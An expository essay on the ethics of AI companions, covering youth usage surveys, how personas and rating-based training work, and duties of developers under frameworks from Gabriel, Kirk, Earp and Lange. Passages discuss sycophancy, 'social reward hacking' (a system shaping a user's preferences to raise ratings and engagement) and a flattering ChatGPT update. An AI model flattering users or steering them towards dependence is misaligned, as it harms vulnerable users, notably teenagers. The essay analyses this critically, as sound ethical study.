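# AI companions: ethical frameworks and the duties of developers, policymakers and users

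## What AI companions are, who uses them and who controls them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a user relates to as a friend, confidant or partner, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. Some companies build apps for such relationships. Replika lets users choose their companion's looks and personality, and Character.AI offers many characters, some from fiction and some modelled on real people. Other users find a companion in a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which they may have first used for help with an essay. Many users of AI companions are under 18, and the company that runs a chatbot can change or withdraw it at will. This raises the ethical question of what developers owe the people who grow attached to their chatbots, and what responsibilities fall to lawmakers, parents and the users themselves.

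People confided in programs long before the programs could hold a real conversation. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum completed at MIT in 1966, did little more than match patterns in a user's statements and turn them back as questions, yet many students who tried it shared quite personal information, as the philosopher Henry Shevlin notes in *All too human?*

### Companion apps and general chatbots

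Shevlin defines "Social AI" as conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs such as companionship and romance. This includes Replika but not ChatGPT, since OpenAI neither developed nor marketed ChatGPT as a friend. Because people also come to use AI tutors, life coaches and general assistants for company, Shevlin adds a further category, "Indirect Social AI". He warns that rules aimed at companion apps may miss these systems altogether.

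He had a second reason for leaving ChatGPT out: it could retain too little of a long conversation to sustain a relationship. That no longer holds, because general chatbots now store notes about a user from one conversation to the next. The distinction now rests mostly on marketing, which is a poor guide to how people use a product. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 about which AI tool they used most often. ChatGPT was the top answer, at 40%, and no dedicated companion app was among the common answers. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." The Jed Foundation, a US charity for young people's mental health, reached a similar finding with the research company Surgo Health. Its *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* describes many young people taking mental health concerns to general-purpose tools, especially when they face barriers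 to care.

If AI companions are defined by how people use them, nobody can tell whether a product is one by inspecting it alone, because the same product is a companion to one person and a search engine to another. Legislators need a test that a company can apply before launch, so they have had to look for other tests. For ethical purposes, defining companions by use seems worthwhile despite this problem, because a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night is as exposed to its developer's decisions as one who confides in Replika.

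### How a chatbot comes to seem a lasting partner

Every current AI companion runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to estimate which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. To write a reply, the model picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the step. It works only on the text it receives. It does nothing between messages and, by itself, keeps no record of earlier conversations.

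The persona comes from instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. These might describe a character named Sam who is dry, affectionate and fond of old films. The model then continues the text in Sam's voice, much as it would continue a scene in a novel. Shevlin sorts personas by origin into those that users design, fixed characters that the company supplies, and imitations of real people, living or dead.

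Software separate from the model handles an AI companion's memory. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is dreading a job interview on Thursday. The software saves a note of this. When she opens the app on Thursday evening, it adds the note to the text the model receives, along with the persona instructions and the latest messages, and the reply opens with a question about the interview. The software added the note only a moment earlier, although to her the companion seems to have kept the interview in mind all week. If someone had deleted the note, the reply would not have included that question.

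Training on human ratings strongly influences the manner of the replies. The developer shows people pairs of replies to the same message and asks which is better. It uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which one raters will prefer. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, generally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If raters prefer warm or flattering replies, the model produces more of them, so Sam can become warm without anyone writing a rule that requires it.

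### Who can change what

A companion involves three parties: the user, the system and the developer. The system is the running software, including its model, persona and memory. The developer is the company that controls how the system behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, even if another company trained the model. For example, a small firm that rents a large laboratory's model, writes a persona for it and sells the result is the developer, although it depends on what the laboratory does with the model.

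| Part of the companion | What the user can usually do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Choose among the models on offer, if there is a choice | Retrain, replace or retire it |
| Hidden instructions | Nothing | Rewrite them at any time |
| Persona | Pick or describe one, where the product allows it | Set its limits or remove it |
| Stored memory | View and delete entries, in many products | Decide what the software saves, for how long, and what reaches the model |
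| Access | Stop using the product | Set prices, age limits and filters, or close the service |

The system itself decides none of this. It may save a memory in the middle of a conversation, but only under rules that the developer wrote. The user, for her part, can always leave, but she cannot take Sam with her, because the model and the instructions stay with the company. (Hobbyists who run an open model on their own machines are user and developer at once.)

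Developers have used these powers on a large scale. In early 2023 Replika temporarily suspended erotic role-play, and users who had treated the companion as a partner found that it had changed. Shevlin quotes one who complained that the company had "basically lobotomized" it. According to a presentation by Robb, who researches teenagers' use of companions, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 after lawsuits alleged links to teenage suicides.

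### Terms for the attachment and its risks

*Anthropomorphic cues* are features that make a system seem human, such as emotion words, a name or an invented past. If Sam's message on Thursday begins "I've been nervous for you all day", that is a false cue, because no process was running during the day that could have been nervous.

A *parasocial relationship* feels mutual to one party although the other cannot return it. Media researchers coined the term for the attachment of television viewers to presenters. The woman with the interview has such a relationship if she stays up late because she thinks Sam would be hurt to miss her goodnight. Unlike a presenter, Sam answers her by name, which makes the mistake easier to fall into. (Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that present systems have conscious states, but adds that the science behind that judgement is unsettled.)

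*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, a user writes that she will refuse a job because the interviewer frowned once, and the chatbot praises her self-respect. *Emotional dependence* is relying on the chatbot for comfort so heavily that being without it causes distress or that it crowds out other support. The user would be dependent if she lay awake because the app was down or stopped ringing her sister, but not merely because she talked to the chatbot every day.

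Shevlin distinguishes users who sincerely treat a chatbot as a person from those whose anthropomorphism is "ironic", a knowing make-believe like a reader's concern for a character in a novel. He suggests that some of the risks are smaller when the attitude is purely ironic, but he reads many users' reports as sincere. His evidence includes the grief over Replika and a survey by Colombatto and Fleming, in which two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious. This evidence does not settle whether users are sincere, because the people journalists quoted on Replika were presumably among the most upset, and a respondent can partly agree that ChatGPT is conscious without feeling any attachment to it. Shevlin acknowledges this uncertainty when he describes the two attitudes as ends of a continuum and asks for better measures.

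### How many people use them, and for what

Reports on surveys often don't distinguish between people who have used a chatbot, people who use one for emotional support and people who regard one as a friend.

The broadest of these measures is whether people use AI at all. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that studies children and media, published a nationally representative survey of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17 in October, which found that 65% had used AI in their free time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the organisation's own summary, reports that 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, and that 73% of children had done so by the age of 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. None of these figures measures attachment. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed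 it "a lot", and 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT when asked for the one platform they could not live without.

An older, much-quoted figure needs similar care. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported in 2025 that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, about a third of them for social interaction and relationships. The questionnaire, as Robb presents it, excluded homework helpers but described companions as something with which one can "chat about your day, interests, or anything on your mind", so a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT about football could fairly have answered yes. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from the Californian school boards' association (CSBA), adds that 13% of those surveyed used such a companion daily.

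The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, released a survey in the same week of October 2026, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covered it together with the Common Sense survey. The Jed figure NPR reported was also nearly two-thirds, but it counted students who used a chatbot both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The foundation's own announcement, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), puts the share who use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed at more than half. The survey covered over 5,500 students, but according to the foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they attended 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with it, which may differ from other schools.

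The wording of a survey question affects the figures even more than the sample does. NPR interviewed a 17-year-old girl who had a chatbot put her tasks in order when she was overwhelmed, and a 15-year-old boy who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK because he was afraid of failing a chemistry test. Both used AI under stress, but only the boy was looking for comfort. Surveys that ask directly about support report lower figures. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and that they appeared to be adding chatbots to conventional help more than replacing it.

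The Common Sense survey of March 2026, which asked about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", falls between these extremes. Of the children who used AI, 37% had done so, or just under a third of all the children in the sample. Most of them did so less than once a week, while 13% of AI users did so at least weekly. The share who had done so rose with age, from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

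Far fewer children would turn to a chatbot first to talk about their feelings. In the same Common Sense Media survey, 56% said they would go first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help with school* (2026) reports that about one in ten of the children surveyed sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do, as did one in four of those who had discussed their feelings with AI.

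Gallup's figure looks much higher. In an online survey it ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, 33% of more than 16,000 young people worldwide said they had an AI companion, according to the 404 Media report that Slashdot quotes in *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). But 93% of respondents also had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, nearly four in five of those with a companion would still have a strong in-person friendship. Romantic relationships with AI are harder to count. The headline of WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* continues "or knows someone who has", so the figure includes students who only know someone who has had one, and many of them may know the same person.

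Account numbers give only a rough idea of how many adults use AI companions. Shevlin cites more than 10 million registered users for Replika alone, but that total counts people who tried it once as well as those who talk to their companion nightly. In a University of Bath study, one in four university students had turned to chatbots for mental health help, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026), and those with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on them. Of the American children, 5% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, but the share was similarly higher among those who were struggling, at 14% of those who often feel lonely and 16% of those who rate their happiness at six out of ten or lower.

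## Deriving duties from the relationship between user and AI

One way to work out what a developer owes its users is to start from relationships between people. Philosophers have long written about what makes someone a good friend or how a doctor should treat a patient, and several groups of researchers have tried to apply those standards to chatbots. Their proposals are easiest to compare on a single case.

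A 16-year-old girl quarrels with two friends who went to a concert without her. That night she tells the story to the general chatbot she uses for homework, and it replies that she deserved better. Within a month she is talking to it every evening, mostly about the quarrel, and she has begun to eat lunch alone and leave her friends' messages unanswered. Teenagers commonly tell chatbots about personal problems. It is uncertain whether the chatbot caused her to withdraw from her friends, since she might have avoided them anyway.

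### Benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, proposed four values for judging a user's relationship with an AI assistant. Most of these researchers worked at Google, which sells such assistants. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, then tied each value to a risk and a set of recommendations. They deliberately set a low standard, counting a relationship as "appropriate" if it isn't inappropriate. Above that minimum, people may want whatever they like from a chatbot.

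*Benefit* is the simplest of the four values. A good relationship need not help all the time, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it. Judged on benefit alone, the girl's first week with the chatbot passes easily, because she can talk about the hurt when nobody else is awake.

*Flourishing* comes from virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with good character. It means growing into the kind of person one wants to be, including one who can live well with others. Manzini and colleagues distinguish it from benefit because benefit covers separate, short-term effects, while flourishing concerns the long term as a whole. The girl may feel better after every conversation and still end the month worse at handling a quarrel. They worry particularly about the "frictionless" relationship, in which the user never encounters another person's will. They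 object that developers who build only for immediate wants leave nothing for users who would like to grow. They don't argue that everyone must use a chatbot for self-improvement, which would be a lot to ask even of human friends.

*Autonomy* is acting on motives of one's own. Medical ethics turns it into a rule about consent, which is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, gives it freely and knows the relevant facts. The girl accepted the terms of service of a homework tool. She never agreed to make it her main confidant, and Manzini and colleagues doubt that one click at the start can cover everything an open-ended assistant may become. They also say that developers should not deliberately design for emotional dependence, and should test for it even where they didn't intend it. (Whether a 16-year-old can consent at all is partly a matter of children's rights, which a later section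 takes up.)

In care ethics, *care* is a commitment to meeting another person's needs, with attention to their circumstances. An assistant can only simulate this commitment, so the duty falls on the developer. The developer should either learn from users what they need and bring in experts who know how to meet those needs, or stay out of the area. Staying out is hard for the developer of a general chatbot, because the user decides what to talk about.

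*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) restates the four values and adds that AI agents should complement human relationships, not replace them. By that standard, the most revealing fact in the case is that the girl eats lunch alone. But the values have no fixed order of priority. If bringing up her friends would support her flourishing but she has said she doesn't want to discuss them, a developer has to decide which value takes priority.

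### Norms that depend on the role

The same conduct can be right in one relationship and wrong in another. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that he is lonely and depressed, and a chatbot that replies that it must change the subject. This is a sensible boundary if the chatbot is a maths tutor, but it looks like a malfunction if the chatbot is a wellness app.

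Their model distinguishes four functions that a relationship may serve:

- Care is helping in response to need, without expecting a particular return.
- Transaction is exchange in which each side keeps count and expects a fair return.
- Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority.
- Mating covers finding and keeping a sexual partner.

Relationships differ in how strongly they call for or rule out care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Close friends expect care, usually avoid keeping count of favours, and often avoid sex. Romantic partners combine care with mating. The relationship between a boss and an employee involves hierarchy and transaction but excludes mating, while a teacher's relationship with a student combines hierarchy with care. Earp and colleagues report that, in a US sample, these profiles predicted how people judged various actions better than genetic relatedness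 or social closeness did.

What the chatbot should do for the girl therefore depends on what it is to her. A friend would comfort her and eventually tell her if she was being unfair. A tutor could offer some emotional support without becoming a friend, perhaps by listening for a few minutes and then suggesting an adult she could talk to. But the chatbot started as her tutor and became her confidant without anyone acknowledging the change. Earp and colleagues advise developers to say which roles they intend, build the system to restate its limits when a user goes beyond them, and survey users from time to time to find out whether they have come to see the product differently.

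Earp and colleagues stress that the model is descriptive. It can help predict that the girl will feel hurt if her confidant suddenly turns brisk, but it can't determine whether the developer would wrong her by making it brisk. To judge that, they rely on ordinary assumptions about harm and benefit, so their ethical conclusions depend on whether those assumptions are sound.

### How the user and the system change each other

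Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, generally treats those goals as fixed in advance. In a long relationship, however, the conversations change both what the user wants and how she judges the replies. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose judging a system by how it and its user influence each other over time, which they call *socioaffective alignment*.

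Suppose that in the first week the girl would give seven out of ten both to a reply suggesting that she ask her friends what happened and to one saying she deserves better friends. After three weeks of hearing the second kind, she would give the first a four and the second a nine. A developer that watches her ratings would see satisfaction climb from seven to nine, but the ratings wouldn't show that her standard had changed. If the developer trained the AI on them, it would get more replies of the second kind.

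Kirk and colleagues call this sort of failure *social reward hacking*. The system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, but harm her long-term well-being. They compare it with a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. Their leading example is sycophancy, and they think the effect may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

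Kirk and colleagues name three dilemmas, and the girl faces all of them. She wants comfort tonight, but in a year she may wish she had kept her friends. Her belief that they were never real friends may be her own conclusion or the product of thirty conversations with the chatbot. The chatbot meets part of her need for company, while she has fewer chances to meet the rest. The researchers note that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, so she can get caught in a cycle of avoiding her friends, feeling lonelier and talking to the chatbot more.

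Kirk and colleagues concede that undue influence is difficult to distinguish in practice from an ordinary change of mind. People also revise their opinion of a friend after a long talk with a sister, and this is not considered hacking. The researchers also acknowledge that much of what is known about people's responses to computers comes from single sessions.

### Where the verdicts agree and differ

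Suppose that on the thirtieth night the girl writes that her friends have texted again and she doesn't feel like answering. The table applies the frameworks to three replies the chatbot might give.

| Reply | Four values | Relational norms | Socioaffective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes her side and invites her to say more | Some benefit, but bad for flourishing if it happens every night | Only half of what a friend would do | Suspect, because it strengthens a pattern that raises ratings and use |
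| Declines to discuss her private life | A lapse in care after a month of listening | Right for a tutor, wrong for a confidant | Stops the influence and the support together |
| Asks whether she would like help with an answer | Serves flourishing and leaves the choice to her | Fits a friend, a tutor or a counsellor | Serves her longer-term interests, if she wants the help |

The third reply does best on every count, and none of the frameworks implies that she was wrong to talk to a chatbot. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind co-wrote the founding papers of all three.

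The three approaches judge the case on different grounds. Under the four values, the girl's withdrawal counts directly against the relationship. Manzini and colleagues add that a relationship can be inappropriate because of its effect on outsiders, which gives some weight to the two friends whose messages go unanswered. Under the relational norms, someone must first decide the chatbot's role, and it isn't obvious whether that should be the developer, the girl or her parents. Assessing socioaffective alignment requires the conversation history, because a single transcript cannot show whether her preferences have shifted. A researcher who wants to know what happened to the girl will need that history, but a developer that needs a rule before launch will find the four values more useful.

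Her age matters too. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Chicago's *Wisdom in the News*, worries most about young people who are still learning what relationships are like. She argues that a sycophantic chatbot they can turn off at will does not prepare them for friendship. She seems right that it is poor practice, but it doesn't follow that the girl should go back to these particular friends. If they have been bullying her, keeping away may be wise. The chatbot has only her account of the quarrel, so it has good reason to ask questions before taking a side.

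### Whether an AI can be a friend

If a chatbot can be a friend, the girl has replaced two friends with a new one, as teenagers often do. If it can't, she is giving up friendship for something that resembles it, and a developer that encouraged her is more to blame.

Both sides of this dispute tend to start from Aristotle's ideal of friendship between people who value each other for their own sake. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, say this friendship has three elements: each friend cares about the other's good for its own sake, both know and welcome this, and they share some part of life. The obvious objection to friendship with a chatbot is that the chatbot doesn't care about anyone.

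In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) argues against the critics that robots can plausibly meet even this ideal. In his favour, nobody observes a human friend's caring directly either. We infer it from what the friend says and does over the years, and if conduct is good evidence of caring in a human, it should count for something in a robot. But training on human ratings explains the chatbot's warm words without any caring behind them, and the girl has no comparable reason to discount what her friends do. Danaher also claims, more plausibly, that even if robots fall short of the ideal, they can fill other friendship roles and can complement and enhance the friendships people have with each other. For example, a chatbot could help the girl write back to her friends.

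Lott and Hasselberger accept that software doesn't love its users, but they base their case on the user's side of the relationship. They argue that being a friend to someone means wanting what is good for them for their own sake, and a chatbot has no good of its own for a user to want. They are responding to the roboticist Kate Darling, who compares our relationships with robots to those with pets, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who defends one-sided affection for robots. A dog may be an unequal companion, but it can live well or badly, so its owner can care about its good. One strength of the argument is that improving a chatbot's conversation wouldn't weaken it. It would fail only if a system came to have interests of its own.

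Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, denies that a language model can give or receive such care, and draws the stronger conclusion that relationships that mimic friendship in a certain way are bad in themselves. On this view, the girl would have lost something even if she made up with her friends and was happier for having talked. But it is hard to see what she would have lost if she knew all along that she was talking to an AI. In a doctoral thesis, Hornsby argues that users who believe a robot is their friend are deluded, while users who only imagine it are playing a game, and that the two cases raise different ethical concerns. This distinction resembles Shevlin's between sincere and ironic anthropomorphism. It gives developers a reason to avoid false cues such as "I missed you", which can lead users from imagining a friendship to believing in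 it.

In the relational norms paper, Earp and colleagues, including the philosopher Sven Nyholm, cautiously accept AI in the role of friend. They think it could do isolated, shy or anxious people enough good to outweigh the worries, partly by letting them practise socialising without fear of rejection. They deny that present systems care about anyone for that person's own sake, and they point out that the caring behaviour may stop when the payments do. They also doubt that an AI could give the kind of love people need, partly because human attention is scarce and a friend who gives it to you has less for others. On this view, a chatbot may do some of what a friend does without being one, and a developer's first duty is to keep that difference clear to the user.

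Sparrow and Brown focus more on why people lack friends than on what a friend is. Their paper *Against Imaginary Friends*, summarised in Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, is mainly about older people. Sparrow says a companion may make someone feel less lonely for a moment, but that person is still alone. Worse, companions can hide the need for reform, so offering them in place of better policy "lets governments off the hook". Two other papers criticise the companies. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions exploit loneliness, and *LLM friends are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) describes a corporation that profits from its users' social difficulties.

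Much of Sparrow and Brown's objection depends on social displacement, the loss of time or contact with people because a chatbot takes their place. Sparrow says that every interaction with a robot is one less opportunity for an older person to interact with a human. This is plausible when a care home buys robots instead of hiring staff. It is less clear for a teenager who talks to a chatbot at midnight, because she may be using it alongside other help, as adolescents in England mostly seemed to do. The point about hidden causes still applies to her. If her school has too few counsellors, her nightly conversations make the shortage easier to overlook. This is no reason to take the chatbot away from her now, but it does mean that lawmakers and schools have duties that developers cannot fulfil for them by designing better chatbots.

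### Norms made for two people

The four values and the relational norms come from dealings between people, who have needs and can be hurt. Some of the norms depend more than they appear to on both parties having needs and something at stake, and a chatbot may have neither.

The norm that one should be there for a friend in trouble works partly because human friends have limits. If a girl brings a friend the same problem ten nights in a row, the friend gets tired. She has an exam in the morning, or troubles of her own, and she asks whether the girl has actually talked to the people involved. Her limits protect the girl as well as herself, because they push the girl back towards other people. A chatbot never tires and has no other commitments, so when it follows the same norm, nothing brings the conversation to an end, and the girl can become emotionally dependent on it.

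Other norms fail in other ways. Friends care for each other, but the chatbot has no needs for the girl to meet. She can't reciprocate its help either, although its developer can collect her money and data. Proper authority arguably requires someone who can take responsibility for an order, and Earp and colleagues note that AI systems arguably lack this capacity. A human friend has something to lose if she gets angry or feels betrayed, but Manzini and colleagues observe that the chatbot is immune to such sanctions.

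Manzini and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that many of the risks come from these differences, so the comparison with human relationships is still a good place to start. This is a fair defence of using the comparison to find what is missing, but it doesn't show that a chatbot should behave like a friend wherever it can. They concede that some users want an AI because it isn't human. The girl may confide in the chatbot because it won't repeat her words at school, and even if it fails as a friend, it might work well as a diary that replies.

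The difficulty affects Kirk and colleagues less. For them a relationship matters mainly because the user perceives one, and it makes little difference whether the AI "feels" anything in return. They can therefore assess the effect on the girl without deciding what the chatbot is. But they have fewer grounds to object to a pleasant illusion that does no harm. They partly address this by asking for systems that help users notice patterns they would reject on reflection.

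Duties that rest only on the user's interests still apply when the friend is a chatbot. Whatever the chatbot's nature, it is wrong to exploit the girl's attachment to it or to deceive her about what it is. She owes it few of the duties she would owe a human friend, so she needn't stay loyal to it or say goodnight. (A later section discusses whether anyone owes an AI something for its own sake.) Because a chatbot doesn't get tired as a human friend does, only the developer can build in the limits that tiredness would set.

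Earp and colleagues compare a developer that provides an AI companion to parents who hire a nanny. The parents set the terms, and if they had to let the nanny go, they would prepare the child for it because they care about the child. A developer has similar power but may not share that concern, and it often benefits when the user keeps coming back. Some writers therefore look to the fiduciary duties of doctors and therapists, who must use the power entrusted to them for their patients' good.

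## Deriving duties from the developer's power over the user

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, so a lawyer may not talk a client into a lawsuit she doesn't need. Ordinary sellers have no such duty, and chatbot companies are currently treated more like them. The law professor Nita Farahany says that doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients but ChatGPT has none to its users, and TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes her with approval.

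The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues for stricter developer duties in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) and, on different grounds, in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026). Both arguments start from the developer's power over the user, and neither depends on whether a chatbot can be a friend. The 16-year-old who confides in her homework chatbot every night is a hard case for both, because the chatbot's developer never offered her a companion.

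### From personal data to companionship

The idea of a digital fiduciary is older than today's chatbots. Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against the clients. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) proposed treating some online services as "information fiduciaries" with a similar duty, even if the company had promised nothing in its terms of service. He argued that the duties should fit the service and the dependence it encourages, so Facebook would not have all the duties of a psychotherapist. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he named the duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, and added that they must also bind anyone with whom the company shares the data.

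The proposal influenced scholars but never took hold in law. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks it targeted the wrong companies, because people don't give a social network a definite task or trust it as they would an adviser. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and these systems encourage that kind of trust.

### How a developer becomes a fiduciary

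Lange's fiduciary argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer has continuing discretion over interests central to the user's welfare, such as her mental health, her judgement and her time.
2. The user can't protect those interests herself, because she can't inspect the training or check whose interests the system serves.
3. She comes to rely on the developer as she confides more and the system adapts to her.
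4. By designing a system that presents itself as attentive and concerned for her, the developer undertakes to act in her interest.
5. Someone who gives such an undertaking, on which the other person reasonably relies, is a fiduciary.
6. The developer therefore owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

Most of the dispute should be about the undertaking. Discretion over someone's welfare is not enough, since employers have it without being fiduciaries. Lange points out that under fiduciary law, an undertaking can arise from how a relationship develops, even if the contract disclaims it. Once it exists, all four duties apply, though they are more demanding for the developer of a companion than for the developer of a productivity tool. Because developers can change so much, he thinks the duties must be open-ended standards rather than fixed rules. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026),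 in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, reach a similar conclusion about legislation.

The developer of the girl's chatbot may have made an undertaking to her, since its software keeps notes on the quarrel and the chatbot told her she deserved better. Lange thinks a general assistant meets the test in ordinary use once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal matters. One objection is that training on ratings can make a chatbot warm without anyone deciding that it should, and an accidental undertaking sounds odd. But the developer tested the chatbot before release and knew how it sounded, and a firm can't easily disown assurances given in its name if it lets customers rely on them.

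Marks accepts that a chatbot's own words can create the duty, and that the company that deployed it is then responsible for meeting that duty. He also distinguishes systems that companies market for a trusted role from systems to which users attribute an authority the system never claimed. The girl's case falls between the two. Her claim is weaker than that of someone who pays for a Replika partner, but it grows stronger the longer the chatbot replies warmly and remembers her.

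### What the four duties require

| Duty | What it requires | Risk it answers | Some of Lange's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Put the user's interests before the developer's own | Replies steer her towards further use | Separate the staff who answer for engagement from those who design the replies; have outsiders review the training; record the reasons for decisions |
| Care | Make competent decisions, and find out what they depend on | Harm builds up too slowly for her to notice | Monitor users in aggregate; set thresholds that catch gradual drift; let independent reviewers check any claim that monitoring costs too much |
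| Candour | Tell her what she needs to know to protect herself | The system promises more than the developer will sustain, or changes without warning | Remove such promises; announce changes in advance, with reasons; let her keep her history |
| Good faith | Revise the system only for purposes that fit the relationship | The developer remakes the system on grounds she never authorised | Document the grounds for major revisions; offer alternative settings; keep the records for later review |

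The developer's duty of care includes a duty to investigate. A teenage user sees only her own conversations, while the developer can see whether thousands of teenagers have gone from asking for homework help to confiding in the companion every night. If the developer could check whether this shift is harming them and doesn't, it breaches its duty, even if it couldn't have prevented any harm.

The chatbot has to be frank in the conversation itself, because a notice at sign-up is not enough. According to Lange, a warning that the chatbot tends to flatter people does little good, since users forget it or assume that the current reply is an exception.

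Good faith covers a case that the other duties miss. Suppose a developer decides that its users would be better off with an assistant that disagrees with them more. It expects usage to fall, announces the change in advance and explains why. It has been loyal, careful and candid, but Lange still counts the revision as a breach, because signing up for an assistant does not mean agreeing to the company's idea of what is good for you. He allows changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse. If a developer wants to protect vulnerable users solely on its own judgement, it must justify the change more fully and consider letting them choose.

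The duty of care requires the girl's developer to look for patterns like hers and respond, while the duty of good faith forbids it from simply remaking the chatbot around its own view of her welfare. Lange would have independent reviewers check where the developer draws the line, but they would still have no rule for drawing it. In the girl's case the two duties need not conflict, since a chatbot that offers to help her answer her friends would satisfy both. The worry about paternalism is also weaker for a 16-year-old than for an adult.

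### Why a conflict of interest is a breach before it does harm

A trustee who puts trust money into a business from which she profits has breached her duty even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary is entitled to a judgement free of that conflict of interest. Lange applies the same rule to chatbots. On his view, the girl has a complaint against a developer that tunes replies to keep her coming back, even if she makes up with her friends next week.

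Whether the developer has a conflict of interest depends on what it optimises. Training on evidence that users are better off creates no conflict. Relying on ratings is mainly a failure of competence, and so of care, because ratings are a poor proxy for users' interests. When the girl's ratings rose from seven to nine because her standard had shifted, a developer could honestly have mistaken the rise for success. The developer becomes disloyal if its staff discover the mistake and leave it uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start, since they link decisions about the companion's replies to the company's gain.

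Fiduciary law sets a fixed order of responses to conflicts of interest. The developer must *eliminate* the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must *neutralise* it by keeping the commercial interest from influencing decisions that affect users. If that fails, it must *cease* the conflicted activity. Separate teams and outside reviews are ways of neutralising the conflict, not eliminating it, because the company still profits from engagement. Lange thinks neutralising is harder here than in finance, because a chatbot's engagement metric may be closely tied to what its training optimises, whereas an adviser's commission is distinct from her advice.

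*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) is more lenient and accepts adequate disclosure as an alternative to eliminating a conflict of interest or refusing service. Disclosure seems insufficient for the girl, because knowing that the company profits when she stays up talking doesn't help her work out which replies to discount.

Lange allows developers to make a profit but calls a conflict of interest a breach even if it does no harm. These claims are in some tension, because every company that sells subscriptions wants its customers to renew, so on a strict reading every commercial companion would be in breach. The order of remedies suggests a milder reading, on which a developer is disloyal only if it leaves the conflict unaddressed. The activity that must cease could then be using retention data to shape replies, which a company can stop without closing the service.

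### The power to rewrite a companion

A developer could honour all four duties and still be able to turn the girl's confidant into something quite different overnight. Lange's other argument is about this power. He holds that the norms of personal relationships, such as commitment and answering for how one treats the other, presuppose three conditions:

- *Independence* means that what each party contributes comes from that party and not from an outsider's specifications. Upbringing shapes a friend, but her reactions are her own. A companion improvises within a tone and limits that its developer has set.
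- *Non-control* means that no outsider can alter at will how either party responds. A café manager sets a barista's hours and uniform, but not how she chats with customers. A developer can change a companion's whole manner.
- *Non-substitutability* means that no outsider can replace or remake a party while the relationship formally continues. When a doctor retires, the patient starts a new relationship with the next one. A developer can replace the model behind a companion while its name and the chat history stay the same.

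AI companions fail all three, so the developer has what Lange calls *unilateral relationship revision power*, the power to change how a companion behaves without being answerable to the user within the relationship. Replika's developer used this power to remove erotic role-play, and OpenAI used it in an update that made ChatGPT too flattering.

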